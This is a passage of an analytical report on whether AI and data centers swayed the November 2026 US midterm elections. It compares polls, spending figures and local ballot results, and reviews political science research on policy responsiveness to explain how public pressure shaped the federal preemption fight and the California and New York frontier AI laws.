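After the midterm elections of November 2026, pollsters disagreed widely about how much AI had mattered. In NBC News' exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers had been a major or crucial factor in their choice of candidate for Congress. Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, gave a figure of 1%. At an event that Mills covered, he said AI was "literally the bottom option" among the things that drove people's votes. Supporters of AI rules prefer the first figure, and the AI industry prefers the second.

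### How 56% and 1% can both be right

Voters in NBC's poll rated each factor separately, so they could call several important. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that 90% rated government corruption as crucial or major, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. With AI's 56%, the total is 382%, so the average voter gave nearly four of these five issues such a rating. Buchanan's description suggests that Cygnal's respondents instead chose their main reason from a list, in which case the shares can't total more than 100%.

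A voter might consider grocery prices crucial and data centers a major factor. She would count toward AI's total in the first kind of poll, but only toward the total for prices in the second. If every voter had her priorities, AI would score 100% in the first kind and zero in the second.

But the format does not explain the whole gap. If voters had picked one of their important issues at random, AI would have received roughly 15% (56 out of 382). It received 1% in Cygnal's poll and 3% in two similar polls, one of them an October NBC survey discussed in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Nearly all the voters who considered AI important therefore considered another issue more important.

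| Poll | What voters did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll (Lundry) | Rated AI and data centers as a factor in their vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| AP Voter Poll (Lundry) | Rated AI data centers as a factor | About 25% crucial |
| NBC News poll, October (Reason) | Named the most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centers |
| TrueDot.ai, October (Lundry) | Named the most important issue in their vote | 3% data centers, 14th of 15 issues |
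| Cygnal (Mills) | Gave what drove their vote | 1% AI, last on the list |

The two surveys that asked for ratings found similar shares of voters who called the issue crucial. The AP Voter Poll had a large sample of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). But NBC's exit poll combined AI and data centers in one item, so the 56% could include voters angry about a new power line near their homes as well as voters afraid of superintelligence.

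An experiment in the TrueDot.ai poll, which OpenAI paid for, suggests that the way a question is asked can also raise the share of voters who say an issue influenced them. The pollsters randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. They asked one half how much the candidates' positions on data centers had affected their choice, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". They first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked only those who said yes how much. Of that whole half, 33% said data centers had influenced them.

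Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points between random halves of the same survey, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of 24. The sponsor's preferences can't easily explain it either, though OpenAI may well have hoped for a low number. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because asking "how much" assumes some influence. It could still be too high, since people often explain their votes after the fact. A lifelong Democrat may sincerely say that a data center influenced her vote when she would have voted the same way anyway.

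AI matters to more voters than it used to. Boudreau reports that the share of Americans who call it a priority for the government more than doubled between December 2025 and September 2026. People may also want action on an issue that did not decide their vote. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

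### From a Manhattan primary to the Senate

Data centers had already come up in the state elections of November 2025, and their critics did well. Fortune (2025) noted that no exit poll showed whether people had voted with data centers in mind. By then two state legislators known for AI safety bills, Alex Bores of New York and Scott Wiener of California, had announced campaigns for the US House, as Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported.

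Bores's race became the biggest fight between the two AI spending networks. He had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, and was running in the June Democratic primary for the state's 12th District, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan.

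Leading the Future may have helped defeat Bores, but the candidate who won was not an ally of the industry either. The primary also can't show whether voters prefer a supporter of AI safety, because both leading candidates ran as supporters. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the network had by then taken part in nearly 30 races and that its money had made AI more visible to voters. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which campaigns for the kind of law Bores wrote, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Being attacked by an unpopular industry may have helped Bores, but $15 million may have helped him too.

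In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. The AI industry's largest spending on a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

Critics of the industry won elsewhere too. *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* (Curi, 2026) describes Gina Hinojosa's victory in the Texas governor's race as a surprise. She had promised to halt data center construction until the state legislature regulated it. Democrats defeated Republican members of Congress in swing districts in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania after advertisements attacked the Republicans for voting in 2025 to block state AI laws. Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's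 AI law as a state legislator, was among the AI safety advocates who had won House seats or were about to.

Neither spending network did well in the closest races, where most of the Republicans they backed lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. An overall win rate would make both look better, but it would be a poor measure of their influence. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Backing a sure winner doesn't change who sits in Congress, though it may earn a lobby some gratitude. A network that backed 40 candidates in safe seats and lost all five of its close races could still report an 89% win rate.

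### Why the spending totals differ

Published figures for AI money in the election range from about $10 million to more than $100 million, mainly because they count different things.

- **Money promised or raised.** Leading the Future launched with around $100 million in backing, which included $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.
- **Spending by every AI super PAC.** The tracker Tech Influence Watch counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle.
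- **Spending by the two networks.** On the morning of the election, Curi (2026), in *Three midterm tests of AI's political influence*, put it at more than $50 million in nearly 50 races.
- **Spending in the general election.** The $10 million figure leaves out the primaries and Public First.

Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million. If all the promised money arrived, it spent about $80 million, slightly more than the tracker found for all AI super PACs combined. The tracker covers only congressional seats, so the rest probably went to state races, advertisements that supported no candidate, and running costs.

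These are large sums for one industry, but Elon Musk alone gave more than $400 million in the midterms. Curi points out that the two networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI. Presumably their consultants thought other subjects would win more votes. The spending therefore did not test arguments for or against AI rules. In October, Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

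### Whether AI swung any race

Democrats would probably have had a very good year without AI. In *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a survey of 3,915 likely voters in late October, they led the House vote by 53% to 44%, and 64% of voters thought the country was on the wrong track. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, accepts that high prices, the Iran war and the usual midterm swing against the president's party pointed to a Democratic victory. He adds that few people predicted its size. In such a year, a candidate who won after attacking data centers could easily have won by attacking something else.

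Ohio is the most promising place to look for an effect. *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election* (Gearino, 2026) calls it the epicenter of the movement against data centers. Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for Senate, ran advertisements calling his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". Lundry says even a memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee reportedly described data centers as an anchor around Husted's neck.

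Brown won by about 2.30 million votes to 2.08 million, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). Data centers could have decided the race by changing minds only if about 112,000 people, or 2.4% of those who voted, switched from Husted to Brown because of them. That is possible in Ohio, but only 3% of voters nationally called data centers their most important issue, and many of those voters must have been Democrats already. In Texas, where the Democrat James Talarico won his Senate race by 12 points, about 6% would have had to switch.

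There is some evidence that AI helped Democrats. A Hart Research poll for the advocacy group Climate Power found that voters in battleground races gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). That is well above the party's nine-point lead in the late October survey, though the two polls covered different voters. Four survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts argue in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have contributed to their defeat. They rely on an August survey in which 65% opposed a data center in their community, which shows that the industry was unpopular but not that anyone changed their vote.

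CBS News found that most voters who opposed data centers voted for Democrats. The same pattern would appear even if data centers had changed nobody's vote, because Democrats were already more likely to oppose them (87%, against 62% of Republicans). Most Republicans who opposed a data center in their area still voted Republican.

Campaign advertising provides a more direct comparison, and it does not support the idea that AI decides how people vote. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. Before the election, campaign workers in both parties told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly. This doesn't prove that the advertisements failed, since candidates in difficult races may have been the most likely to run them. Victories in four swing districts are also weak evidence that they worked, because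 Democrats won many such districts that year.

Reason's explanation is that nearly every candidate had turned against data centers, so few Democrats could stand out by opposing them. Two governors fit this explanation. A campaign adviser said at the event Mills covered that Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. An issue can't decide a race if the candidates agree on it, but it may have influenced the candidates before anyone voted.

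AI may well have added to some Democratic margins, particularly in Ohio, and it could have tipped a very close contest. The evidence does not show that it tipped any particular race, and the national mood is enough to explain most results.

### The local votes on data centers

Opposition to data centers clearly decided the local ballot measures. Voters approved 27 that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build, so the side opposing development won 40 of 41.

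The industry's only victory came in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The vote was hardly an endorsement of the industry, since the ballot wording, as Lundry notes, did not mention data centers.

Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) gives CNBC's count, also 41 measures, in ten states. Lundry, who ran a website tracking the results, counts 47, of which opponents of data centers won 46. He counts four rezoning votes in Wilmington, Ohio, separately and includes several general planning rules, which may explain the difference. Talking Points Memo reports that even the shorter list includes a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage.

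Most of the results were not close. By Lundry's figures, opponents won about 77% of the vote on the median measure. In Wilmington, about 80% of voters chose to overturn the city council's rezoning of 546 acres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. Mills quotes Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, who saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

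These places were not typical of the country. A measure usually reaches the ballot because residents or officials are already fighting over a project. Only about 260,000 people voted on the 47 measures combined, equal to about 6% of the turnout in Ohio's Senate race. But polls suggest that other communities would vote similarly. In a Gallup poll published in May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, and 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). By November, NBC and CBS polls both found 76% of voters opposed.

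### Power bills or distrust of AI

Campaigners for frontier AI rules would like to count these voters as allies. Whether they can depends on why people voted as they did, and there are two plausible explanations.

People may have been voting on the local effects of data centers. When TrueDot.ai asked what worried voters about data centers, 23% said higher electricity bills, 15% said strain on the power grid and 13% said water use. Another 15% said harms from AI. In the University of Massachusetts researchers' August survey, people explained their opposition in their own words, and their reasons included damage to the environment (28%) and to their quality of life (15%), such as noise. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also emphasizes energy bills, land use and local control.

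Opposition also grows as data centers get closer to home. In a Stockton University poll that Lundry cites, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in their own state and 65% in their own town. A person who feared what AI companies might build would have little reason to care which town the data centers were in. The ballot results follow a similar pattern, with opponents averaging 79% in votes on a particular project but only 51% in votes on planning procedures that did not mention data centers.

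The strongest support for the local reading comes from committed supporters of President Trump. In a CNBC poll reported in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27% wanted a pause. Yet only 29% would support a data center within ten miles of home, so many of those who favored continued development would not support a data center nearby.

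Companies can address practical objections to data centers by spending money. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide moratoriums softened if AI companies would pay for the electricity costs and reduce the damage to the local environment. ControlAI therefore seems right to fear that a data center paying for its own power could satisfy some people.

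On the other reading, data centers are the only part of the AI industry that ordinary people can vote on, so they attract anger about the rest of the industry. Buchanan's focus groups called them "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some participants wondered whether the buildings would be used for surveillance. Telling participants that data centers also run navigation apps and Netflix did little to change their minds. Persily thinks general anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings, though he does not dismiss their complaints about water and electricity.

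Some of this anger is about who gets to decide. In TrueDot.ai's poll, 28% said politicians who weren't listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the facilities themselves. In Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026), an organizer in El Paso says that rural Texans connected school closures with the billions their state was giving to data centers. Mamo, the campaign adviser, heard from voters who felt the world was moving too fast and out of their control. A lower power bill may not satisfy people with these complaints. Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from its own poll, and reports that a "data center dividend" promoted by President Trump appears to have backfired.

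The two polls on money may conflict less than they seem to. Many people could want a promise to cover the costs a data center imposes, because that is fair, and still resent a check for accepting the data center, because that can feel like a bribe.

Neither reading makes the local votes a mandate for frontier AI rules. Even the 15% who mentioned harms from AI may have been thinking of jobs or privacy. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI. If that figure and the 76% against local data centers describe the same electorate, between 34% and 58% of voters hold both views, and at least 18% oppose local data centers but not the building of superintelligent AI. Campaigners could start with the large group who oppose data centers, but they would have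 to explain to many of them how the two issues are connected.

The votes could also affect frontier AI, whatever voters intended, because developers need data centers to train and run their models. Curi's post-election article estimates that nearly two-thirds of the American data center capacity planned for 2028 could face delays, although most analysts do not expect Democrats to block construction permanently.

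### Data that would isolate AI's effect

Exit polls can't separate the effect of AI from that of everything else voters disliked in 2026. Precinct results could better show the effect of data centers, because they record how people voted rather than what they remember. Within one race, researchers could compare precincts near a proposed data center with precincts that had similar voting histories but no project nearby. If Democrats gained nine points near the sites and six points elsewhere, the data centers would be a likely cause of the extra three points, since both groups of voters would have had the same candidates and national news.

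Developers do not choose sites at random, so the researchers would need to check that the two groups' votes had shifted in similar ways in earlier elections. They could then repeat the comparison in Ohio, Texas and Georgia. Winning Democratic candidates for governor in those states had taken hard-line positions on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

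That method would not work for frontier AI, which has no particular location. A candidate-choice experiment would be more suitable. Respondents would choose between pairs of invented candidates whose party and positions on prices, immigration and AI testing varied at random, much as Lundgren and Tallberg varied their invented laws. The experiment would measure the share of people who rejected their own party's candidate over AI testing, and how large a difference on prices it took to reverse that choice. Even this would exaggerate the effect in a real election, where many voters never learn what a candidate thinks about AI.

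Campaign groups could test whether advertisements about AI change how people vote. Guardrails Alliance, which supports AI regulation, and the Democratic group Tomorrow Together both ran advertisements about candidates' records on AI in 2026. Next time, they could randomly show an advertisement about AI in some areas and one about prices in others, for the same candidate, and compare the results. They would need to interview some of the same voters before and after to find out whether the advertisement changed their choice or only gave them a new reason for it.

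A primary would be a particularly good place to test whether AI decides how people vote, because voters can't choose between the candidates by party. The primary in New York's 12th District had enough money and attention, and would have been close to an ideal test if Lasher had opposed AI rules.

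## How far policy follows public opinion

Even if voters had chosen every winner in November 2026 for their views on AI, the law would change only when those winners acted, and they might listen to people other than their voters. Political scientists have argued for decades about responsiveness, the degree to which policy changes when public opinion changes. Very little of their evidence is about AI, but it covers far more decisions than a study of the few existing AI laws could.

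### The near-zero result

The best-known answer is that ordinary Americans have little influence on policy. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) analyzed 1,779 survey questions asked between 1981 and 2002, each about a specific change in national policy. For each question, Gilens had estimated support at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles, recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

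Gilens and Page wanted to separate each group's influence from the others', so they put them all into one regression. In simplified form, it was

chance of adoption = a + b₁ × middle-income support + b₂ × affluent support + b₃ × interest groups' position.

Each measure ran from 0 to 1. The estimated effect of middle-income support on whether a proposal passed was 0.03, compared with 0.76 for affluent support and 0.56 for interest groups. If the affluent and the interest groups felt the same about both proposals, the one most popular among middle-income people was only about 3 percentage points more likely to pass than the least popular one, and the true difference could easily be zero.

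When Gilens and Page examined middle-income support alone, it appeared important, with an estimate of 0.64. Nearly all of that effect disappeared once they accounted for support among the affluent. They also found a strong bias toward the status quo. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time.

### How often the rich and the middle disagree

Critics replied that the two income groups mostly want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, examined the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of both groups agreed on 89.6% of them. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, a gap that chance could easily produce. But policy changes that only the affluent favored were adopted 37% of the time, compared with 26% for changes that only the middle favored.

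The affluent did not always pull policy to the right. For instance, they favored wider access to the abortion pill RU-486 and got it, even though middle-income people objected. *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (Enns, 2015) argues that middle-income people don't revolt against this system because policy matches their wishes about as often as it matches those of the affluent.

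Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, answered that ordinary citizens can get the policies they want without having influence, if they happen to agree with people who do. He and Page had said in their original article that this often happens. Gilens also pointed out that the affluent were twice as likely to get policies they strongly favored. Enns, in *Reconsidering the Middle*, replied that this advantage affected about 20 outcomes, or 1.1% of the data.

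Researchers also disputed whether the regression could be trusted when the groups' preferences were so similar. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, ran simulations and concluded that the regression tended to greatly underestimate the influence of middle-income people. Gilens found that Bashir had discarded about 95% of his simulated datasets, and that those he kept had unusually weak links between middle-income opinion and policy. Without that filter and another change Bashir made to the data, estimates of middle-income influence as low as the original appeared less than 1% of the time. Gilens and Page rejected all the main criticisms in a 2016 reply hosted by Good Authority, a political science site.

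### The 2026 reanalysis

The debate reopened in May 2026, when Enns (2026) reexamined a different part of the evidence in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. Gilens had earlier found that, among policies on which two income groups differed by more than 10 points, support among the poor made no difference to what passed. Enns shows that this result could appear even if the poor had as much influence as the rich.

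Simpson's paradox can hide the influence of the poor on policy. Suppose that, among policies the affluent like more than the poor do, 30% pass when 30% of poor people favor them, and 40% pass when 50% do. Among policies the affluent like less than the poor do, 20% pass when 50% of poor people favor them, and 30% pass when 70% do. Within each set, more support from the poor raises the passage rate. But if a researcher combines the two sets in equal numbers, the passage rate is 30% at every level of support, and the poor seem to have no influence.

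Gilens's estimates were 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent. When Enns adjusted for the difference between the two sets of policies, the estimates became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

He thinks the data cannot show whose preferences lawmakers follow, so he does not conclude that the poor have equal influence. When he simulated a world in which only the affluent mattered, a corrected analysis still showed the poor having about as much influence, because the two groups' opinions are so similar. He thinks the 2014 regression has a related weakness because its results depend on an uncertain estimate of how strongly the survey errors for different income groups are correlated.

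Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires”*, accepts much of the statistical argument but doubts that it changes the political picture, since the rich still seem to have more say. Enns agrees that the very rich probably do, but the data contain almost nothing about them. The "affluent" family in these studies earned about $155,000 in 2022 dollars, roughly what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, would make.

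The dispute over income matters less for AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found that richer people were more supportive of regulating AI, so middle-income and affluent people probably agree on most of the relevant questions. Conflict is more likely between most of the public and a well-organized industry.

Enns combined all income groups into one public and compared its influence on policy with that of interest groups. The estimates were 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. The difference between the public and business groups was not statistically significant. These are correlations, and people may sometimes adopt a view because politicians they like already promote it. Still, the near-zero result seems too weak a basis for telling voters they have no influence. Business also seems to have a good deal of influence.

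### A public that works like a thermostat

Opinion also responds to policy, which makes polls about new laws easy to misread. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, starts from the fact that pollsters usually ask whether the government is doing too little or too much. The answer depends on what people want and on what they think they already have. He writes it as

R = P* − P,

where P* is the policy the public prefers, P is current policy, and R is the relative preference, or how much more policy the public wants. If politicians respond, they move P toward P*. That shrinks R, and the public asks for less, just as a thermostat stops calling for heat once the room is warm.

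This works even if nobody has an exact figure in mind. Some people want more than others, and P* stands for the person in the middle.

Wlezien tested the public's half of the model on American federal spending from 1977 to 1991. He measured R as the share of people who said the government spent too little minus the share who said it spent too much. When Congress raised defense spending by 1% after inflation, R for defense fell by 2.7 points, other things being equal. It rose when Americans came to dislike the Soviet Union more, presumably because they saw a greater need for defense. The exact figures are uncertain because he had only 15 years of data, but the pattern held when he left out the years with the biggest spending increases.

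People followed social spending much less closely. They generally did not react to changes in spending on particular programs such as education or health, but they reacted weakly to changes in the total. Wlezien suggests that people heard in the news that the government was cutting "social programs" but heard little about which ones.

To apply the model to AI, imagine a scale of strictness from 0, meaning no rules, to 100, meaning a complete ban.

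| Stage | Preferred (P*) | Current (P) | Demand for more (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first law | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| After the first law | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| After a frightening incident | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| After a second, very strict law | 80 | 85 | −5 |

The first law cuts demand from 50 to 20, although people are as worried about AI as before. They want the same amount of regulation and now have most of it. A newspaper might misread the drop as falling support for regulation, and an industry lobbyist would certainly present it that way. Campaigners can still expect the second law to be harder to pass than the first, unless something raises P* in the meantime.

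A weak or narrow law could reduce public pressure for stronger ones. What people think a law does matters as much as what it does, and Wlezien's results on social spending suggest that people may not distinguish one AI law from another. If so, a law on deepfakes could reduce the pressure for rules on frontier AI, even though it would not affect frontier AI. This would support ControlAI's fear that governments will settle for half measures.

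Public opinion on AI may not follow the same pattern as opinion on defense spending. AI's capabilities keep growing, which could keep raising P* and so keep demand for regulation high whatever lawmakers do. AI policy also has no annual budget figure for reporters to publish. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues argue that the thermostatic model describes opinion on issues where the parties regularly disagree, and that opinion moves differently on nonpartisan issues and on those that reflect long-term cultural change. Majorities of both parties want strict AI rules, so it is not yet clear which pattern opinion on AI will follow.

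Pollsters could test fairly cheaply whether the thermostatic model holds for AI regulation. Annenberg's question about whether the government has done too little to regulate AI already measures relative preference. Pollsters would need to keep asking it before and after a well-publicized law passes, and ask separately how strict people want the rules to be. The model predicts that the share saying "too little" will fall after the law passes, while the strictness people want will stay about the same.

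### Quiet politics

Voters can keep policy in line with their views only if they pay attention to it, and on many subjects hardly anyone does. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In a hostile takeover, one company buys another against the wishes of the second company's managers, so these rules decide who controls a country's largest firms. Most voters neither follow nor understand them. Culpepper found that the rules tended to follow what organized managers wanted, whichever party was in power.

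Business has several advantages when an issue is technical and gets little attention. Managers know how their industry works, so officials depend on them for information. Governments often hand the drafting to a committee or an informal working group, and managers get seats on it. Journalists who don't know the subject rely on company experts to explain it. A politician who fought the managers would gain little, because few voters would hear about it.

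Business loses much of this advantage when an issue becomes salient. Culpepper's contrasting case is executive pay, which angers even people who have no interest in company law. Once voters are paying attention, a politician can win support by opposing business, and managers' expert advice starts to look self-interested. Companies can still lobby and win, but they have to make their case in public.

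Culpepper's evidence comes from detailed case studies, so it can't show how large the advantage is. Salience is also not the only difference between executive pay and takeover law. Most obviously, executive pay is easier to understand. But if his argument is right, the Gilens and Page data have an important gap. Pollsters mostly ask about policies that people have at least heard of, so the 1,779 proposals leave out much of the quiet lawmaking in which he would expect business to do best. Both sides in that debate may therefore be overestimating the public's influence over policy as a whole.

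Most people can say whether a company should have to test a dangerous frontier AI model before release. The questions of how much computing power should trigger the requirement, which tests count and who may see the results get less public attention, but the answers determine whether the law has any effect. A campaign could win public support for mandatory testing on television and still lose on these details in a working group.

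Culpepper's theory also suggests that Leading the Future took a risk by spending so openly on elections, because an industry has the least advantage on issues that are visible to voters. Axios reported that the network's money had made AI more visible to them.

### Telling legislators what voters want

Experiments can show whether voters cause lawmakers to act, because researchers can choose at random which lawmakers hear from voters. In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's governor called the legislature into special session to consider spending proposals. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent half the legislators the results for their own districts. The legislators who received the results were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

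The session suited the experiment well because it came up quickly and legislators had little other information about what their districts thought of the proposals. On abortion or guns, a legislator usually already knows what the district thinks and has made promises. A specific AI rule is probably more like the New Mexico proposals, at least until the parties take firm positions on it.

In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) tested how legislators respond to constituent pressure as well as information. They worked with a campaign for an anti-bullying bill in Michigan and randomly chose which state legislators would get calls from constituents who supported it. Being assigned to receive calls raised a legislator's probability of voting for the bill by about 12 percentage points, which could decide a close vote.

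However, an anti-bullying bill is a very easy test for campaigners, because no industry depends on bullying and nobody was spending millions of dollars to defeat members who voted yes. A call about frontier AI would have to compete with company lobbyists and perhaps with members' fear of attack advertisements, so the 12-point effect is better read as what calls can do without strong opposition.

Legislators also have to look at the information. Kalla and Porter (2021), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to use a website showing what their constituents thought about various policies. Only 11% did, and they were no better afterward at estimating their constituents' views. The New Mexico results concerned a vote coming up soon, which may be why legislators there paid attention.

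In an experiment about AI policy, Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, worked with The Future Society, an AI policy think tank, to email more than 7,000 US state legislators. Some emails told a story about AI's effects, some gave expert information, and others only described the organization. The researchers then measured engagement, for instance by counting clicks on links to more material. Stories and expert information attracted interest about equally, and both attracted more than the plain message.

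This result suggests that people who aren't specialists can also raise AI effectively with lawmakers. A constituent who can describe what a chatbot did to a family member may get as much attention as a researcher with a report. But a click takes little commitment, and it may have come from a staff member. The experiment did not test how legislators vote, or whether those drawn in by a story go on to support a rule that would have helped.

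### Conditions to check in the AI cases

Together, these studies suggest that voters influence some policy decisions but have very little effect on others. Evidence on five points would help show whether voters had much influence on a particular AI law.

1. Reporters covered the rule while lawmakers could still change it. General coverage of AI is not enough, and stories that appeared after the signing came too late.
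2. Lawmakers learned what their own constituents thought of that rule, for example from a district poll, a wave of calls or a local vote. A national poll showing that people want AI to be safe gives a state senator little to go on.
3. Voters and organized business wanted different things, and the final text was closer to what voters wanted. If companies supported the law, or weakened it until they could live with it, its passage is poor evidence of public influence.
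4. Public demand came before politicians' support. If party leaders chose a position and their voters then adopted it, the influence ran in the other direction.
5. Demand for more regulation fell after the law passed. If it did not, people may have missed the law, or their worries may have grown just as fast.

Few laws will meet all five conditions, and a law that meets most of them may still exist more because of a determined sponsor than because of voters. No one can check the fifth condition until some time after a law has passed.

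The public also has more success stopping policy changes than starting them. In the data that Branham and colleagues used, middle-income majorities blocked 67 of the 107 changes that only the affluent favored, but won just 20 of the 78 that they favored and the affluent opposed. On that record, voters who want to keep Congress from overriding state AI laws have better odds than voters who want Congress to pass a strict AI law.

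## What public pressure did to AI laws in the United States and Britain

The clearest American example of public influence on AI policy is a proposal that failed, which fits the finding that the public blocks changes more often than it starts them. This section calls public pressure decisive if the outcome would probably have been different without it, and contributory if it only made the outcome more likely or changed part of the text. Timing is weak evidence of either, because public worry about AI was high throughout the debates of 2024 to 2026. The wording of a law is better evidence because it shows which side gave way.

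### The freeze on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill by a single vote, and some members had not noticed that it would freeze state AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterward that she would have voted no if she had known.

By the time the Senate voted on July 1, the freeze was in the news. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to it, along with child safety groups and musicians. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the freeze's main supporter in the Senate, but soon abandoned the compromise and moved to delete the freeze. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it.

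That tally overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for deletion once he had lost. The best rival explanation is that state officials were defending their own powers, which governors will do without pressure from voters. But the House had passed the freeze when it was getting little public attention, and the Senate dropped it after a month of publicity. Public pressure was probably decisive if it includes the groups and state officials who claimed to speak for voters, and it at least contributed if it includes only ordinary people who contacted their senators. Much of the argument was about children and artists, so the vote is weak evidence about support for rules on frontier AI.

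### Preemption by executive order

Supporters of a freeze on state AI laws tried again in late 2025, this time through the annual defense bill, and failed again. On December 11, President Trump signed an order to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them. Sanders and Schneier call the order a gift to industry lobbyists and say it defied voters in states as different as California and South Dakota.

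A president cannot repeal a state law, so it stays in force unless Congress or a court overrides it. Their claim that the order "neutered" the states therefore goes too far. New York's governor signed a frontier AI law about a week after the order, California's took effect three weeks after it, and Illinois passed one in 2026. The order may still have discouraged states that cannot afford a long lawsuit.

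Public pressure did not prevent the order, since a president needs nobody's vote to sign one, but it may have influenced the exception for child safety. Under the order, advisers were to draft a national law that would override state AI laws but leave state child safety laws in place. Concern about child safety had helped to defeat the freeze in July. A simpler explanation is that the White House needed the votes of senators such as Blackburn, although those senators were partly responding to parents.

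### California's veto and its second attempt

SB 1047, which California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered only the AI models that were most expensive to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. AI safety groups, Encode and Hollywood actors campaigned for the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress opposed it. Before the final vote, legislators dropped a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

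Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Companies had also lobbied hard for a veto, and either their lobbying or his stated reason could explain his decision. Public support, which varied with how pollsters described the bill, was too weak to prevent the veto.

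Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, reporting of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, around those ideas. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and no new liability for catastrophes, and legislators removed outside audits from an earlier draft. Expert advice, a persistent sponsor and the support of a leading AI company explain most of why it passed. Public pressure was at best a contributing factor. It had helped defeat the freeze that summer, which left California free to act, and general support for AI rules made it easier for Wiener to try again.

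### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act by large majorities in June 2025. That version barred companies from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. A group of parents asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it unchanged, while technology companies wanted it weakened or vetoed.

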